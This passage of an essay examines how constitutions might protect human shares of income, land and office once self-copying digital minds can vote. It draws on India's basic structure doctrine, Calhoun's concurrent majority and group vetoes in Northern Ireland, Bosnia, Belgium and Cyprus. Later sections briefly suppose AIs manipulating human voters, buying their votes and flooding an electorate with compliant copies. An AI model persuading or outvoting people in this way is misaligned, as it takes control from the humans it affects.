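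Four of the five judges who heard the election case, *Indira Nehru Gandhi v. Raj Narain*, had been in the minority in 1973, but they treated *Kesavananda* as binding. The court struck down these provisions, though the judges gave different reasons. Khanna reasoned that an election nobody can challenge is incompatible with free and fair elections, and so with democracy. Justice Mathew objected that Parliament had settled a dispute between two parties without applying any law to it. Justice Chandrachud called the amendment an outright negation of equality because it put one office-holder above the rules that bound every other candidate.

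Gandhi still kept her seat. Parliament had also rewritten the election statute retroactively, so that the conduct in question was no longer an offence. The court upheld that statute and reversed the High Court. Parliament thus achieved by ordinary law the result that the judges had stopped it from reaching by amendment.

The government tried again in 1976 with the Forty-second Amendment. One part barred courts from questioning any amendment and declared that there was "no limitation whatever" on Parliament's power to amend. Another extended Article 31C from laws about the distribution of wealth to laws serving any of the constitution's directive principles, a list of social and economic goals for the state. A textile company whose mill the government had nationalised challenged both parts.

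In the Supreme Court of India's *Minerva Mills Ltd. & Ors. v. Union of India & Ors* (1980), the majority struck down both parts. The constitution had given Parliament a limited power to amend, and the holder of a limited power cannot use it to make that power unlimited. The limit on amendment was therefore itself a basic feature. The two-step method that removed Portugal's economic clauses in 1989 would fail in India, because the repeal of the limit would be void.

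The second part failed because almost any law can claim to serve some social goal, so most legislation would have been exempt from the rights to equality and freedom. The majority reasoned that removing a right completely in one field can abolish it just as surely as weakening it everywhere. They also refused to save the amendment by interpreting it narrowly, holding that judges must read constitutional amendments as Parliament wrote them. The two German judges who dissented in 2004 wanted the same approach to the amendment on bugging homes.

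Parliament had meanwhile kept adding laws to the Ninth Schedule, which had 284 entries by 2007, many unrelated to land. One was a Tamil Nadu law on landed estates. The court had struck down its provisions on forest land in 1972, and Parliament put the whole law into the schedule two years later. In *Coelho*, nine judges held unanimously that courts could review any law placed there since 24 April 1973, the date of *Kesavananda*. They objected that each entry exempted a law from the entire chapter of fundamental rights, and that nothing limited which laws Parliament could add.

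*Coelho* also changed how judges review an amendment. A court first asks whether the shielded law violates a fundamental right and, if it does, whether the violation damages the basic structure. The court considers the amendment's actual effect, not its form. The judges described the doctrine as a wall around certain rights that limits the "ability of majority to intrude upon them".

### How a court decides that a feature is basic

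The usual test for whether a feature is basic comes from Chandrachud's opinion in the election case. A judge examines the feature's place in the scheme of the constitution, its object and purpose, and how its absence would affect the constitution as an instrument of government. Judges draw on the preamble, on how the articles depend on each other, and on the debates of the assembly that wrote the constitution. An explicit mention helps but is not necessary. For example, no article covers secularism as such, and judges infer it from several separate rights.

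Parliament may change a basic feature of the constitution, so before striking down an amendment, a judge must find that it damages or destroys the feature. For example, Parliament could remove the high courts' jurisdiction over one type of dispute without damaging judicial review, provided that an equally independent body heard those disputes instead.

The court has never issued a complete list. The main features that its judges have recognised are these:

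| Ruling | Features |
|---|---|
| *Kesavananda* (1973), Chief Justice Sikri | Supremacy of the constitution, republican and democratic government, secularism, separation of powers, federalism |
| *Kesavananda* (1973), other judges in the majority | National sovereignty and unity, individual dignity, the duty to build a welfare state |
| Election case (1975) | Free and fair elections, the rule of law, equality |
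| *Minerva Mills* (1980) | Judicial review, the limited amending power, the balance between fundamental rights and directive principles |
| *Coelho* (2007) | The principles behind the rights to life, equality and basic freedoms, and the right to petition the Supreme Court |
| Judicial appointments ruling (2015) | Independence of the judiciary |

Most of these features concern how the state governs. The welfare-state duty comes closest to an income entitlement, but it entitles nobody to a particular amount and does not favour humans over other residents. National unity protects India's territory as a whole, not any group's share of it. Khanna held in 1973 that the right to property was not part of the basic structure, and in 1978 Parliament removed it from the fundamental rights by amendment. The landlords whose lawsuits had produced the doctrine were left with an ordinary legal right that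 Parliament can regulate by statute.

An Indian court would therefore be unlikely to find that a human share of land or income was basic unless the constitution already gave that share a central place. Judges would have much more reason to treat human entitlements as basic if the constitution mentioned them in its preamble and built several institutions around them than if it added them in a single late article.

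### No text and no fixed list

Critics first point out that India's constitution has no eternity clause, although Germany had adopted one, Article 79(3), a few months before India completed its text. Chief Justice Gajendragadkar argued similarly in *Sajjan Singh* that if the drafters had wanted to put fundamental rights beyond amendment, they would have taken care to say so. Verfassungsblog's *50 Years of Kesavananda Bharti* defends the doctrine but sets out the charge that judges invented a power to define the constitution's identity and gave themselves the final say on amendments.

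The charge is more serious because there is no fixed list of basic features. Each judge in the *Kesavananda* majority chose different features, and later judges have kept adding more. Parliament can find out whether a feature is basic only through litigation. India's vice president made the democratic argument in 2023, calling the doctrine a "wrong tradition" and asking how Parliament's power to amend could depend on another institution.

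Defenders reply that the critics exaggerate how much the doctrine forbids. Verfassungsblog points out that the judges used the strong verbs "damage" and "destroy" and avoided "change". On its reading, India could even replace parliamentary government with a presidential system if citizens demanded this and Parliament agreed. Keeping the list of basic features open leaves room for society to develop beyond the concerns of 1950. The court has annulled only a handful of more than a hundred amendments, which supports the claim of restraint.

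The defence is strongest for the cases of 1975 and 1980. A government that had jailed its opponents was using amendments to put itself beyond the courts, and no written clause prevented it. The defence is weaker where judges have a stake in the result, as in the 2015 ruling that preserved their control over judicial appointments. Verfassungsblog concedes that judges may overreach and may reject legislators' views on matters about which people can reasonably disagree.

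Indian politicians now invoke the doctrine before an amendment has passed. In August 2025 the government introduced a bill that would remove any minister, including the prime minister, who spends 30 consecutive days in custody on a serious charge. Opposition members argued that it violated the basic structure, because the police could bring down an elected state government without proving anything in court.

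### Reception in other countries

Bangladesh adopted the doctrine in 1989, when its Supreme Court annulled an amendment that had split the High Court into regional benches. In 2011 Parliament wrote the idea into the constitution with an amendment that added Article 7B, which declared the constitution's basic provisions unamendable. In December 2024 the High Court annulled Article 7B, along with several other parts of the same amendment.

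Bangladesh's experience with caretaker governments supports the critics who complain that the doctrine has no fixed content. From 1996 the constitution required a neutral caretaker government to run the country during elections. In 2011 the Supreme Court held by four votes to three that this violated the principle of democracy, part of the basic structure, because unelected people were governing. In November 2025, after an uprising had driven out the government that benefited from that decision, the court relied on the same principle to reverse it and restore the caretaker system for future elections.

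Colombia's Constitutional Court developed a narrower test in 2003. The 1991 constitution lets it review amendments only for procedural errors. The court reasoned that the power to amend the constitution does not include the power to replace it, so a body that replaces it acts without authority, which is a procedural error. Judges identify a defining element of the constitution, examine what the amendment puts in its place, and annul the amendment only if the new element is opposed to the old one or wholly different. Under this test, the court allowed President Álvaro Uribe a second consecutive term in 2005. In 2010 it stopped a referendum on a third, partly because a president in office for twelve years would have appointed most of the officials meant to check presidential power.

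No single appointment by Uribe would have been unlawful, but the judges considered what he would control after enough time. That reasoning is useful for human entitlements because a growing electorate should also be judged by the control it would accumulate.

In Kenya, two lower courts relied on the basic structure doctrine in 2021 to block a package of 74 amendments that the president supported, but in March 2022 six of the seven Supreme Court judges held that the doctrine does not apply there. The constitution of 2010 already lists its most important matters, including the sovereignty of the people and the bill of rights, and requires a referendum to change them, so the judges saw no need for an unwritten limit. They still stopped the package, on the ground that the president had misused a procedure meant for ordinary citizens.

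The Kenyan argument is persuasive as long as the voters in the referendum are the people the constitution was meant to protect. If copied minds could vote, the referendum would be one more threshold they could pass by increasing their numbers. Kenya also requires a turnout of at least a fifth of registered voters in at least half of its 47 counties, but a bloc that could register anywhere would meet that requirement too.

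### Written and implied limits compared

A written clause gives Parliament better notice of a limit than a doctrine developed by judges. India's Parliament learned of the limit only when the judges announced it, though they made this fairer by sparing earlier amendments. Justice Bhagwati wrote in *Minerva Mills* that after *Kesavananda* Parliament had "no excuse for saying that it did not know". But sparing earlier amendments means that the first one to breach the limit may stand. In *Golaknath*, the challenged amendment survived although the majority thought that Parliament had lacked the power to pass it.

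Implied limits are more flexible than written ones, so courts can use them against new kinds of attack, but judges can also change their minds about what the limits protect. Portugal had to violate the text of its own constitution to get rid of collectivisation, whereas an Indian court could simply stop treating such a feature as basic. That would be a risk for humans who wanted a guarantee to last several centuries. After fifty years of peaceful coexistence, judges might decide that human control of some institution had never been essential.

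The judge-made doctrine works best against evasion. A court that looks at effects can catch an amendment that avoids every protected word, and *Minerva Mills* prevents parliament from repealing the limit first. But parliament can sometimes reach its goal by ordinary law, as it did to protect Indira Gandhi's election. It can also try to curb the court's powers. Slovakia's Constitutional Court annulled part of an amendment on implied grounds in 2019, and the next year parliament amended the constitution to forbid such review. An Indian court would treat that prohibition as void, but the Slovak court has had to work under it.

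Pakistan's constitution bars courts from questioning amendments, yet most of the country's Supreme Court judges accepted in 2015 that the amending power has limits. In November 2025 the Twenty-seventh Amendment moved constitutional cases to a new court, and the government selected its first judges. Two Supreme Court judges resigned in protest. A written eternity clause would have been just as vulnerable to such a change, since it also needs someone to enforce it.

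Both devices depend on judges, but an implied limit depends on them for its existence as well as its enforcement. *Kesavananda* was decided by one vote. The day after the ruling, the government passed over three senior judges who had ruled against it and made A. N. Ray, a member of the minority, chief justice. In November 1975 Ray assembled thirteen judges to reconsider the decision, then dissolved the bench after two days of argument. If the bench had overruled *Kesavananda*, nothing in the constitution's text would have preserved the limit. A German court could interpret Article 79(3) so narrowly that it had almost no effect, but later judges could still apply its text.

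A constitution can also combine the two. A written list gives notice of the entitlements that humans care about most, and a general clause forbidding any amendment with the same effect would authorize judges to deal with attacks that the list omits. Such a clause would answer the complaint that judges invented their power, but not the complaint that nobody can predict how they will use it.

### An amendment that admits copied minds

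Suppose a constitution makes a human share of income, land and public office unamendable. Parliament then passes an amendment that gives every digital mind, including each copy, one vote. The 100 million humans of the earlier example keep all their listed entitlements, but they lose control of the institutions that carry them out once the digital minds outnumber them. No court has decided such a case, so we can only infer how one would probably rule from decisions about human voters.

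A court that read the clause literally would uphold the amendment, because the electorate rule is not on the list. Germany's court, which reads Article 79(3) narrowly, might well do the same. The human share would remain law, but the new majority would elect the legislators who define "income", fund the land registry and might eventually choose the judges.

The Indian approach gives humans a better chance. Under *Coelho*, judges look at the consequences of an amendment, and this one would transfer control over every entitlement at once. The court would not have to wait for that to happen. In *Minerva Mills* the government objected that the dispute was hypothetical, and the judges replied that the amendment already permitted violations by its own force. Judges could say the same of an amendment that admitted one million copies, about 1% of the electorate, and allowed any number to follow.

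The hard part for the judges would still be naming the feature that the amendment destroys. They might hold that human control of the state is basic. *Coelho* offers some support, since it quotes an earlier judgment according to which individuals have basic rights because they are "members of the human race". But that passage explains why humans have rights and does not imply that nobody else may have them. Past extensions of the vote also count against such a ruling. An amendment passed in 1988 lowered India's voting age from 21 to 18, adding tens of millions of voters, and no court found that this had damaged democracy.

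Free and fair elections would be a safer ground. An election is hardly fair if its result depends on who can pay for the most copies, and Khanna already treated fair elections as part of democracy in his 1975 opinion. Judges could accept this argument without ranking one type of voter above another, because the objection is to unlimited copying and not to digital minds as such. But it would also protect humans less, because Parliament could satisfy it with an amendment that let digital minds vote but capped their number or made copies share a vote. A cap set at twice the human population would still leave humans in the minority.

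Timing could defeat either argument. If judges followed *Golaknath* and applied a new limit only to later amendments, the copies already admitted would keep their votes. In 1967 the court could let land redistribution stand without threatening its rule for the future. Letting an enlarged electorate stand would threaten the new limit, because that electorate would choose the Parliament that responded to the ruling. A court would need to suspend the amendment before the first election under it, or annul it retroactively.

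India might be able to give digital minds the vote without amending its constitution. Article 326 gives the vote to every citizen who is at least 18, and Parliament regulates citizenship by ordinary law. If the courts accepted that a digital mind can be a "person", Parliament could naturalise such minds by statute. A new copy would then have to wait 18 years to vote, unless the courts counted the age of the original. The basic structure doctrine would offer little protection against such a statute. In November 2024, in a case about Islamic schools in Uttar Pradesh, the Supreme Court held that judges may not strike down ordinary legislation merely for violating the basic structure. Human challengers would have to show that the statute violated a specific provision of the constitution. The obvious candidate is the guarantee of equality, which digital minds could also invoke.

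## The case for a separate human vote: concurrent majorities and group vetoes

An amendment that let copied minds vote would endanger human entitlements because all ballots would be counted together. A constitution could instead count human votes separately. Under a concurrent majority rule, each named group must separately approve a change, so even if digital minds controlled every other institution, they would still need human agreement to alter the protected entitlements.

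A separate vote would let humans exchange a share of farmland for a share of computing power if they decided that the computing power mattered more to them. Under an eternity clause, they would have to override the constitution's text to do this, as Portugal's politicians did in 1989. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many specific permanent choices early, especially choices that might remove the will to reverse them. A human vote follows that advice better than an unamendable share does. No country has tried a separate human vote with digital minds, so any claim about its effects is an inference from the vetoes that human groups hold over one another.

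### Why copying does not affect the human count

Suppose an amendment to a protected entitlement needs two thirds of all votes and the approval of more than half of all registered human voters. With *n* registered human voters, the second condition requires more than *n*/2 human votes, however many digital minds vote. If two thirds of all votes were enough, a united bloc of *d* digital minds would need only (2*n* − *d*)/3 human votes, and that number falls to zero as the bloc grows. For a country of 100 million human voters, the two conditions compare as follows.

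| Digital minds voting for the amendment | Human votes needed for two thirds of a single count | Human votes needed for a separate human majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 million | Just over 50 million |
| 50 million | 50 million | Just over 50 million |
| 100 million | 33.3 million | Just over 50 million |
| 200 million | None | Just over 50 million |
| 10 billion | None | Just over 50 million |

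An amendment has to pass both the single count and a human majority, so humans are always protected by whichever is harder to meet. That is the single count while there are fewer than 50 million digital minds, and the human majority from 50 million upwards. Humans could also set the threshold for their own vote at two thirds, which would require 66.7 million human votes however many copies existed.

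The rule should count registered voters, not just votes cast. If only 40 million humans voted, a majority of them would be little more than 20 million people, a fifth of the human electorate.

Under this rule humans can give up or trade an entitlement, but once the digital bloc passes 50 million, humans cannot enlarge one alone because they can no longer reach two thirds of the single count. If a constitution instead let humans change their entitlements by their own vote alone, 50 million and one people could award themselves any share of the economy, and the digital majority would have little reason to keep respecting the arrangement.

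A human vote on constitutional amendments alone would also not prevent equal payments per head from shrinking below what a human needs, because that can happen without an amendment. To prevent it, the human vote would have to cover ordinary laws on the protected matters too. A chamber elected only by humans could handle those laws more easily than repeated referendums.

### Calhoun's argument

The classic theory of such vetoes comes from John C. Calhoun, a South Carolina politician who served as US vice president and senator. *A Disquisition on Government*, published in 1851, a year after his death, starts from the claim that elections stop rulers from oppressing the voters but do not stop one part of the community from using the government against another.

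Calhoun's main example is taxation. Even if everyone pays equal taxes, the state cannot spend the money equally, because returning to each person what they paid would make the tax pointless. Calhoun therefore distinguishes taxpayers, who pay more than they receive, from tax-consumers, who receive more than they pay. Their interests conflict over every budget, and the larger group can enrich itself through laws that look fair. A digital majority that voted for equal payments per head would fit this description.

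Calhoun argues that written limits on government do not help unless the people they protect can enforce them. The majority can protect itself through elections and does not need the limits, so it comes to see them as a nuisance and interprets them loosely. The minority interprets them strictly, but Calhoun expects it to lose this contest of "construction against construction" because the majority has the power to act on its reading. Dividing power between branches of government does not change this if the same majority comes to control them all.

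Calhoun's argument is an objection to both Germany's eternity clause and India's basic structure doctrine, because both depend on judges whom the majority may eventually appoint. He overstates it, since India's Supreme Court did resist Indira Gandhi's government, but the retreat of Turkey's constitutional court supports his concern.

Calhoun's remedy is to consult each major interest separately, through its own majority, and to require the consent of all. He calls this the concurrent majority, as distinct from the numerical majority of the usual count. Each interest can then veto the others, and he holds that this veto, or "negative" power, is what makes a constitution.

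Group vetoes can also help the case for giving digital minds political rights. Calhoun thought that a society with such vetoes could safely give every adult male citizen the vote, because numbers alone would no longer decide who controlled the state. Similarly, humans with a secure veto would risk less by letting digital minds vote.

### A theory built for slaveholders

Calhoun's theory served the slaveholding states, which were becoming a minority in the Union. A veto would have let them block any federal action against slavery. In an 1837 Senate speech, reprinted as *Senator John C. Calhoun Sees Slavery as a "Positive Good"*, Calhoun called slavery a good and spoke openly of representing slaveholders' interests. The Bill of Rights Institute's *Is the Concurrent Majority Theory Faithful to the Ideals of the Constitution?* notes that Calhoun consistently defended the slaveholding states in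 his political thought.

About 58% of South Carolina's people were enslaved in 1850. Under Calhoun's scheme, a majority of the state's white men would have exercised the veto meant to protect South Carolina, and the enslaved majority would have had no say. An essay in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2021) asks why Calhoun regarded white slaveholders, but not the people they enslaved, as a minority in need of protection. The *Disquisition* suggests an answer, since it rejects the idea that all people are born free and equal and describes liberty as "a reward to be earned" that some peoples do not deserve.

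Other writers have tried to use the mechanism without its original purpose. *Calhoun's concurrent majority as a generality norm* treats it as a way to enforce the principle that laws should not discriminate between groups. Prospect's *A new model for workplace democracy* (2025) describes Isabelle Ferreras's proposal for companies to have two elected chambers, one for workers and one for owners, each able to veto the other's decisions. Membership in these groups is not fixed at birth, and the scheme gives workers a veto they previously lacked.

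Group vetoes can therefore be separated from slavery, but only if everyone they affect has some political standing. Calhoun's version gave a veto to people who already held total power over others. A human veto would resemble this in a society where digital minds had morally important interests but no vote. It would be easier to defend if digital minds could vote and outnumbered humans, because it would then protect the weaker side.

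The size of the protected share also matters. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They still think preserving some human privileges could be a defensible compromise, comparable to the protection societies already give to minorities who are expensive to support, such as elderly and disabled people. In their example, humans keep 0.01% of all resources, which could satisfy most human wishes in an economy vastly larger than today's while leaving almost everything to others. A veto that protected nine tenths of the world's land would be closer to what Calhoun wanted than one that protected such a small share.

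### Vetoes over almost any law: Northern Ireland and Bosnia

Read's *Majority Rule versus Consensus* tests Calhoun's ideas against modern attempts to govern divided societies by consensus, including those in Northern Ireland and the former Yugoslavia. Both places adopted group vetoes to end armed conflicts.

Northern Ireland's group veto dates from the Good Friday Agreement of 1998. Each member of its Assembly registers as unionist (in favour of staying in the United Kingdom), nationalist (in favour of a united Ireland) or "other". Under section 42 of the *Northern Ireland Act 1998*, 30 members can present a "petition of concern" about any matter due for a vote. The matter then needs cross-community support, which means either a majority of all members voting, including majorities of both unionists and nationalists, or 60% of all members voting, including at least 40% of each of those two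 groups.

Parties in the Northern Ireland Assembly used the petition of concern freely. The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years* counted 115 petitions in the 2011–2016 term, against 31 bills and motions. Members of the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) signed 86 of them. With 38 of the 108 seats, the party could start the procedure alone, and it had enough of the unionist members to win the vote that followed. In November 2015 it blocked same-sex marriage, which the Assembly had just approved by 53 votes to 52. Petitions also shielded politicians who faced reprimands three times during the term.

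The Alliance Party's *Reform of Petition of Concern essential after latest abuse says Tennyson* calls the petition of concern a "sectarian veto" that protects parties instead of minorities. Alliance has a stake in this because its members register as "other" and so belong to neither of the groups whose separate majorities count. But the numbers support part of the complaint, since same-sex marriage did not divide unionists and nationalists as communities. Nationalists and the smaller parties also used petitions, including against welfare cuts.

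A 2020 agreement led to a 2022 Act that tightened the rules on petitions of concern. The UK government's *The Third Report on the Use of the Petition of Concern Mechanism* lists the changes. A petition now needs signatures from at least two parties and a written statement of its grounds, and 14 days must pass before the vote. It can no longer stop a bill at its second stage, when members debate the general principles, and it cannot apply to motions without legal effect.

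The 2017 election had probably done more to limit the veto, because it left no party with 30 seats. agendaNi reports that the next successful petition after the one on same-sex marriage did not come until January 2026, when it defeated a motion about seeking observer status in the European Union. The motion was not binding, so the reform should have exempted it. The SDLP, the opposition party that objected, said in *O'Toole* (2026) that the Assembly had still not written the reform into its standing orders.

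Bosnia and Herzegovina's veto comes from the peace agreement that ended its war in 1995. The upper house of its parliament has five Bosniak, five Croat and five Serb delegates. A majority of any of these groups can declare a proposed decision destructive to its people's "vital national interest", which the constitution does not define. According to the Parliamentary Assembly of BiH, the decision then needs a majority of the delegates present from each group. If most delegates of another group object to the declaration, a commission of three delegates, one from each group, has five days to settle the dispute. If it fails, the case goes to the Constitutional Court, which checks whether the group followed the correct procedure.

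In 2013 Bosniak delegates invoked a vital interest to object to the use of an urgent procedure to pass a law on personal identity numbers. The old law had lapsed after a court ruling, and newborn children could not get the numbers, which they needed for passports. The BiH Dayton Project reports that the long delay had already caused mass protests. In September the Constitutional Court of Bosnia and Herzegovina ruled that the objection was procedurally invalid, because a proposal to deal with a bill urgently was not the kind of "decision" that the veto covers.

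The three-member commission is a poor mediator. The Constitutional Court of Bosnia and Herzegovina records that in a 2017 dispute the commission's Croat and Serb members maintained their view that the bill did Bosniaks no harm, and the case went to court. Republika Srpska, the mainly Serb half of the country, has its own version of the veto. Grujić (2026), in *Bosniak Caucus veto referred to RS CC*, reports that talks there over several laws also failed in July 2026 and that the entity's constitutional court would decide.

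People who belong to none of the three peoples have no veto and cannot sit in the upper house. The European Court of Human Rights has ruled this exclusion discriminatory. Željko Komšić, a member of the country's presidency, asked the Constitutional Court to annul the corresponding rules in both halves of the country. Avaz's *Komšić urges Constitutional Court that provisions on vital interest be declared unconstitutional* quotes the complaint that the three peoples may declare anything a vital interest.

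### Vetoes over listed matters: Belgium and Cyprus

Belgium requires separate majorities only for certain laws. Under Article 4 of its constitution, as reproduced in Constitute's *Belgium 1831 (rev. 2025)*, a law that moves the boundary between language regions must win a majority in both the Dutch-speaking and the French-speaking group in each house. Most members of each group must be present, and two thirds of all votes cast must be in favour. Dutch speakers hold about three fifths of the seats in the lower house, but they cannot redraw the boundary without majority support in the French-speaking group.

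The same rule covers part of the electoral system. A dispute over voting districts around Brussels helped leave Belgium without a full government for 541 days in 2010 and 2011. The parties then split the contested district and agreed on special arrangements for voters in the former province of Brabant. The *Belgian Constitution Extracts* show that only a law passed by the Article 4 majority can change those arrangements. Neither language group can therefore change them without the other's consent, but the two can change them together, which is roughly what humans would want from a human vote.

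Belgium's rule has a serious gap. According to the constitutional lawyer Behrendt, the ordinary procedure for amending the constitution requires a two-thirds majority but no separate majority in each language group, so two thirds of both houses could delete Article 4 itself. French speakers can block this as long as they hold more than a third of the seats and vote together. Humans would lose that protection once a population that can copy itself had doubled a few times. A human veto would therefore have to cover any amendment to the veto itself and to the rules on who may vote as a human.

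Cyprus combined group vetoes with an unamendable core when it became independent from Britain in August 1960. Country Studies' *1960 Constitution* describes a House of Representatives with 35 Greek Cypriot and 15 Turkish Cypriot members, in which taxes, changes to the electoral law and laws on separate municipalities needed a majority in each group. Eight Turkish Cypriot members could therefore block a tax. The size of the two communities would have justified a division of 40 to 10, but the five extra seats added nothing to this power, since six members out of ten could also have blocked a tax.

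The basic articles of Cyprus's constitution could not be amended at all, even if the Greek and Turkish communities both agreed. Amending most other articles required the votes of two thirds of each community's representatives, as the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Constitution* explains. Turkey is a party to the dispute over Cyprus, but neither side contests this part of the text.

Cooperation failed almost at once. Greek Cypriots delayed the separate municipalities and the quota that gave Turkish Cypriots 30% of civil service posts. In 1961 Turkish Cypriot members responded by refusing to renew tax laws. The IACL-AIDC Blog's *The role of "smallness" in the Cyprus constitutional breakdown of 1963* describes three fundamental articles, including the one on separate majorities, as ineffective from the start because they depended on the communities cooperating. In November 1963 President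 Makarios, a Greek Cypriot, proposed thirteen amendments that would have removed the main vetoes. Fighting broke out in December, a little over three years after independence. According to Country Studies' *1963 Constitutional Breakdown*, Turkish Cypriots then withdrew from the government, and by 1965 Greek Cypriots fully controlled it.

The conflict had causes other than the vetoes. The communities had fought in 1958, and many Greek Cypriots thought that foreign powers had imposed the constitution. But the unamendable articles made matters worse, because even if Turkish Cypriots had been willing to trade a veto for something else, there was no lawful way to change the articles concerned. Humans who wanted both unamendable provisions and a group veto would do better to keep the unamendable list very short and leave the particular shares of income and land to a human vote.

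Cyprus also shows that a veto is useless to a group that the majority can govern without. After the Turkish Cypriot members left, the House went on passing laws, and in 1964 the Supreme Court accepted this as necessary.

### Deadlock

Calhoun expected the charge that vetoes would paralyse government. The *Disquisition* replies that people who must agree to act usually do, because they fear anarchy more than they dislike compromise. For example, twelve jurors must agree on a verdict, and they nearly always do. The Six Nations, a confederacy of Native American peoples, gave each of its 42 council members a veto and became the most powerful confederacy in its region. In Poland any member of parliament could block a law, yet by Calhoun's account the system lasted for more than two centuries.

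These examples are weaker than they look. Jurors gain nothing personally by holding out, and if they cannot agree, the court can hold another trial. In Poland, only one parliament passed any laws during the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, and the country's neighbours had divided all its territory by 1795. The essay in *Liberty Matters* argues that Calhoun's remedy is unworkable and that mutual vetoes could produce gridlock just as easily as compromise.

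The modern cases suggest that the damage from a veto depends on what happens while the parties disagree. If nobody agrees to move Belgium's language boundary, it stays where it is. During deadlocks in Cyprus and Bosnia, however, Cyprus's tax laws expired and Bosnian babies had no identity numbers. A human veto would be less disruptive if it protected arrangements that continued by default, such as a fixed percentage of revenue paid automatically each year. If parliament had to renew the share in every budget, each side could withhold its agreement to force concessions from the other.

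Delay could also feel longer to digital minds than to humans. Shulman and Bostrom expect that some digital minds could think much faster than humans. To a mind that ran a thousand times faster, the 14-day wait in Northern Ireland would feel like about 38 years. Digital minds might find even a short human deliberation intolerable, which is another reason to limit the veto to a few matters.

In Northern Ireland, deadlocks over same-sex marriage and welfare ended when the UK Parliament legislated in the Assembly's place. Humans and digital minds would probably have no such outside authority. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that "treaty bots", AIs that both sides build and inspect together, might enforce an agreement on minority rights. But these would help more with enforcing an agreement than with reaching one.

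### Fixed groups and divided interests

A group veto rewards politicians for speaking only to their own group, and it disadvantages anyone outside the recognised groups. Steven Agnew, then leader of Northern Ireland's Green Party, proposed abolishing the community labels and requiring a two-thirds majority instead, according to The Detail's *Petition of concern*. That reform is sensible where the population is stable, but it would not protect humans living among digital minds, which could copy themselves until they held two thirds of the votes.

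Classifying voters as human might do less harm than classifying them by ethnicity. It is usually easy to check whether a voter has a human body, and the law already records births. The veto would also apply to only a few subjects, so on everything else humans could form parties with digital minds who shared their views.

A separate human vote protects what most humans want to keep, but humans do not all have the same interests. Calhoun assumed that the members of each group would have the same interests, and concluded that individuals could safely trust their group's majority. Suppose that digital minds offered to buy the territory of a country with three million inhabitants, and that the money would go to all humans. A human majority might well accept, and the inhabitants would lose their home by a vote that was supposed to protect them. Smaller groups of humans would therefore still need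 rights that the human majority could not sell.

### Inflating the human roll

A separate human vote protects humans only if nobody can copy human voters. Bostrom and Shulman hold that an emulation of a human brain can be conscious, and that a person could survive as an emulation of their own brain. If so, an uploaded citizen has a good claim to keep the vote. If every copy of that citizen had the same claim, uploads could outnumber the other human voters as quickly as any other digital bloc could, and whoever owned the most hardware would control the veto.

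Eric Schwitzgebel, in *New in Draft*, imagines a rich AI that makes a million duplicates of itself in time for the November elections. Making the duplicates wait before they can vote would only postpone the problem. Schwitzgebel thinks eighteen years would be too long to make mature minds wait, but that with a seven-year wait there could still be political chaos after a few elections.

A better rule would attach each human vote to a recorded human birth. An upload could use the vote of the person it came from, but copying the upload would not create more votes. People who replaced parts of their brains with hardware would keep their votes, because their birth records would not change. The rule would exclude an emulation with no single human original, such as one made by merging two people, so the constitution would still need a legal definition of a human.

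### Votes won by payment or persuasion

A digital majority that cannot outvote humans could try to buy their votes. If 45 million of 100 million human voters already favoured an amendment, it would need only about five million more. Buying those votes at $20,000 each would cost $100 billion, which might be a small sum in a digital economy. A secret ballot makes this risky because the buyer cannot check how anyone voted.

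A secret ballot does not stop anyone from offering to pay every human $20,000 if the amendment passes. Such an offer is hard to condemn, since the rule exists to let humans trade their entitlements for something they prefer. But people who needed money immediately might give up an income that later generations would have relied on. The constitution could require two human votes ten years apart, which would give people time to reconsider and let some of the next generation vote.

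Poland's system was much easier to corrupt than a separate human vote would be. Calhoun admits that Poland's neighbours exploited the veto to control the election of its kings. They could paralyse parliament by bribing a single member, whereas the opponents of a human entitlement would have to win the support of half of all humans.

Persuasion is harder to guard against. Bostrom and Shulman warn that powerful AIs, or people who use them, might find humans easy to persuade. They suggest limiting people's exposure to such systems, for instance by having a "guardian AI" assess what another AI tells its user. Uploaded voters would be especially vulnerable, because an attacker with a stolen copy could try thousands of arguments on it and use the most effective one on the original. A human veto protects humans only while they can form their own opinions. An eternity clause has an advantage, since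 nobody gains by persuading voters to approve a change that the constitution forbids them to make.

### A matching veto for digital minds

By Calhoun's logic, digital minds should have a veto too. They might need one in the early years, while humans outnumbered them, because a human majority could otherwise make laws about their deletion or forced labour without consulting them. A veto would give a limited say to AIs like Emma, the voteless AI imagined in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*. It would also answer the charge that the human vote only protects a ruling group.

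*Artificial Persons* supports this kind of separate treatment, though it does not discuss vetoes. It argues that artificial persons would have valid claims but should not automatically receive the same rights as humans, because they differ from humans in what makes them one individual, what keeps them in existence and why they cooperate. Two chambers with different powers would be consistent with that view. But a digital chamber that could block every law could bring the state to a halt. A veto limited to a few matters, such as deletion, involuntary copying and changes to a mind's goals, would be less risky.

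One veto probably could not represent all digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom point out that some would differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat. A mind that lives for an hour and a mind that expects to last for centuries may want opposite laws on deletion. Giving each type its own veto would lead back to the Polish system, especially if anyone could obtain another veto by designing a new type.

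Copying also causes more trouble in a digital chamber than in a human one. The human roll grows slowly, but a company could fill the digital roll with copies of one obedient model. Those copies could then consent to whatever the company wanted on behalf of every digital mind. Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent gives AIs little protection where a designer has engineered it, or where one unusually compliant individual copies itself to meet demand. Whoever made the most copies would control the digital veto, unless the constitution also limited how copies count.

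## The case for limiting who is counted: shared votes for copies and bans on AI personhood

A limit on how copies count would stop one company from controlling a digital chamber, and it could also help protect human entitlements. Copying endangers those entitlements mainly because the usual electorate rule would give every new mind a vote. If copying added no votes, the 100 million human voters in the earlier example could keep their majority and defend their income, property and land through ordinary politics. The constitution would then not need a list of protected entitlements, which drafters might word badly and judges might read narrowly.

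Bostrom and Shulman argue that if nobody regulates the reproduction of digital minds, whatever multiplies fastest in the very short run will override the values of existing governments and electorates. The mildest remedy lets digital minds vote but stops copying from adding votes, while the strictest denies AI systems legal personhood so that they cannot become voters.

### One vote for a thousand copies

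In the simplest version of Shulman and Bostrom's shared vote, the original and its copies each hold an equal fraction of one vote. If a voter makes 999 copies of itself, each of the thousand minds holds a thousandth of a vote, whereas a rule of one vote per mind would give them 1,000 votes in total. If 700 of them favour an amendment and 300 oppose it, they add 0.7 votes to one side and 0.3 to the other. The voter gains no influence by copying itself, and loses sole control of its vote if the copies come to disagree.

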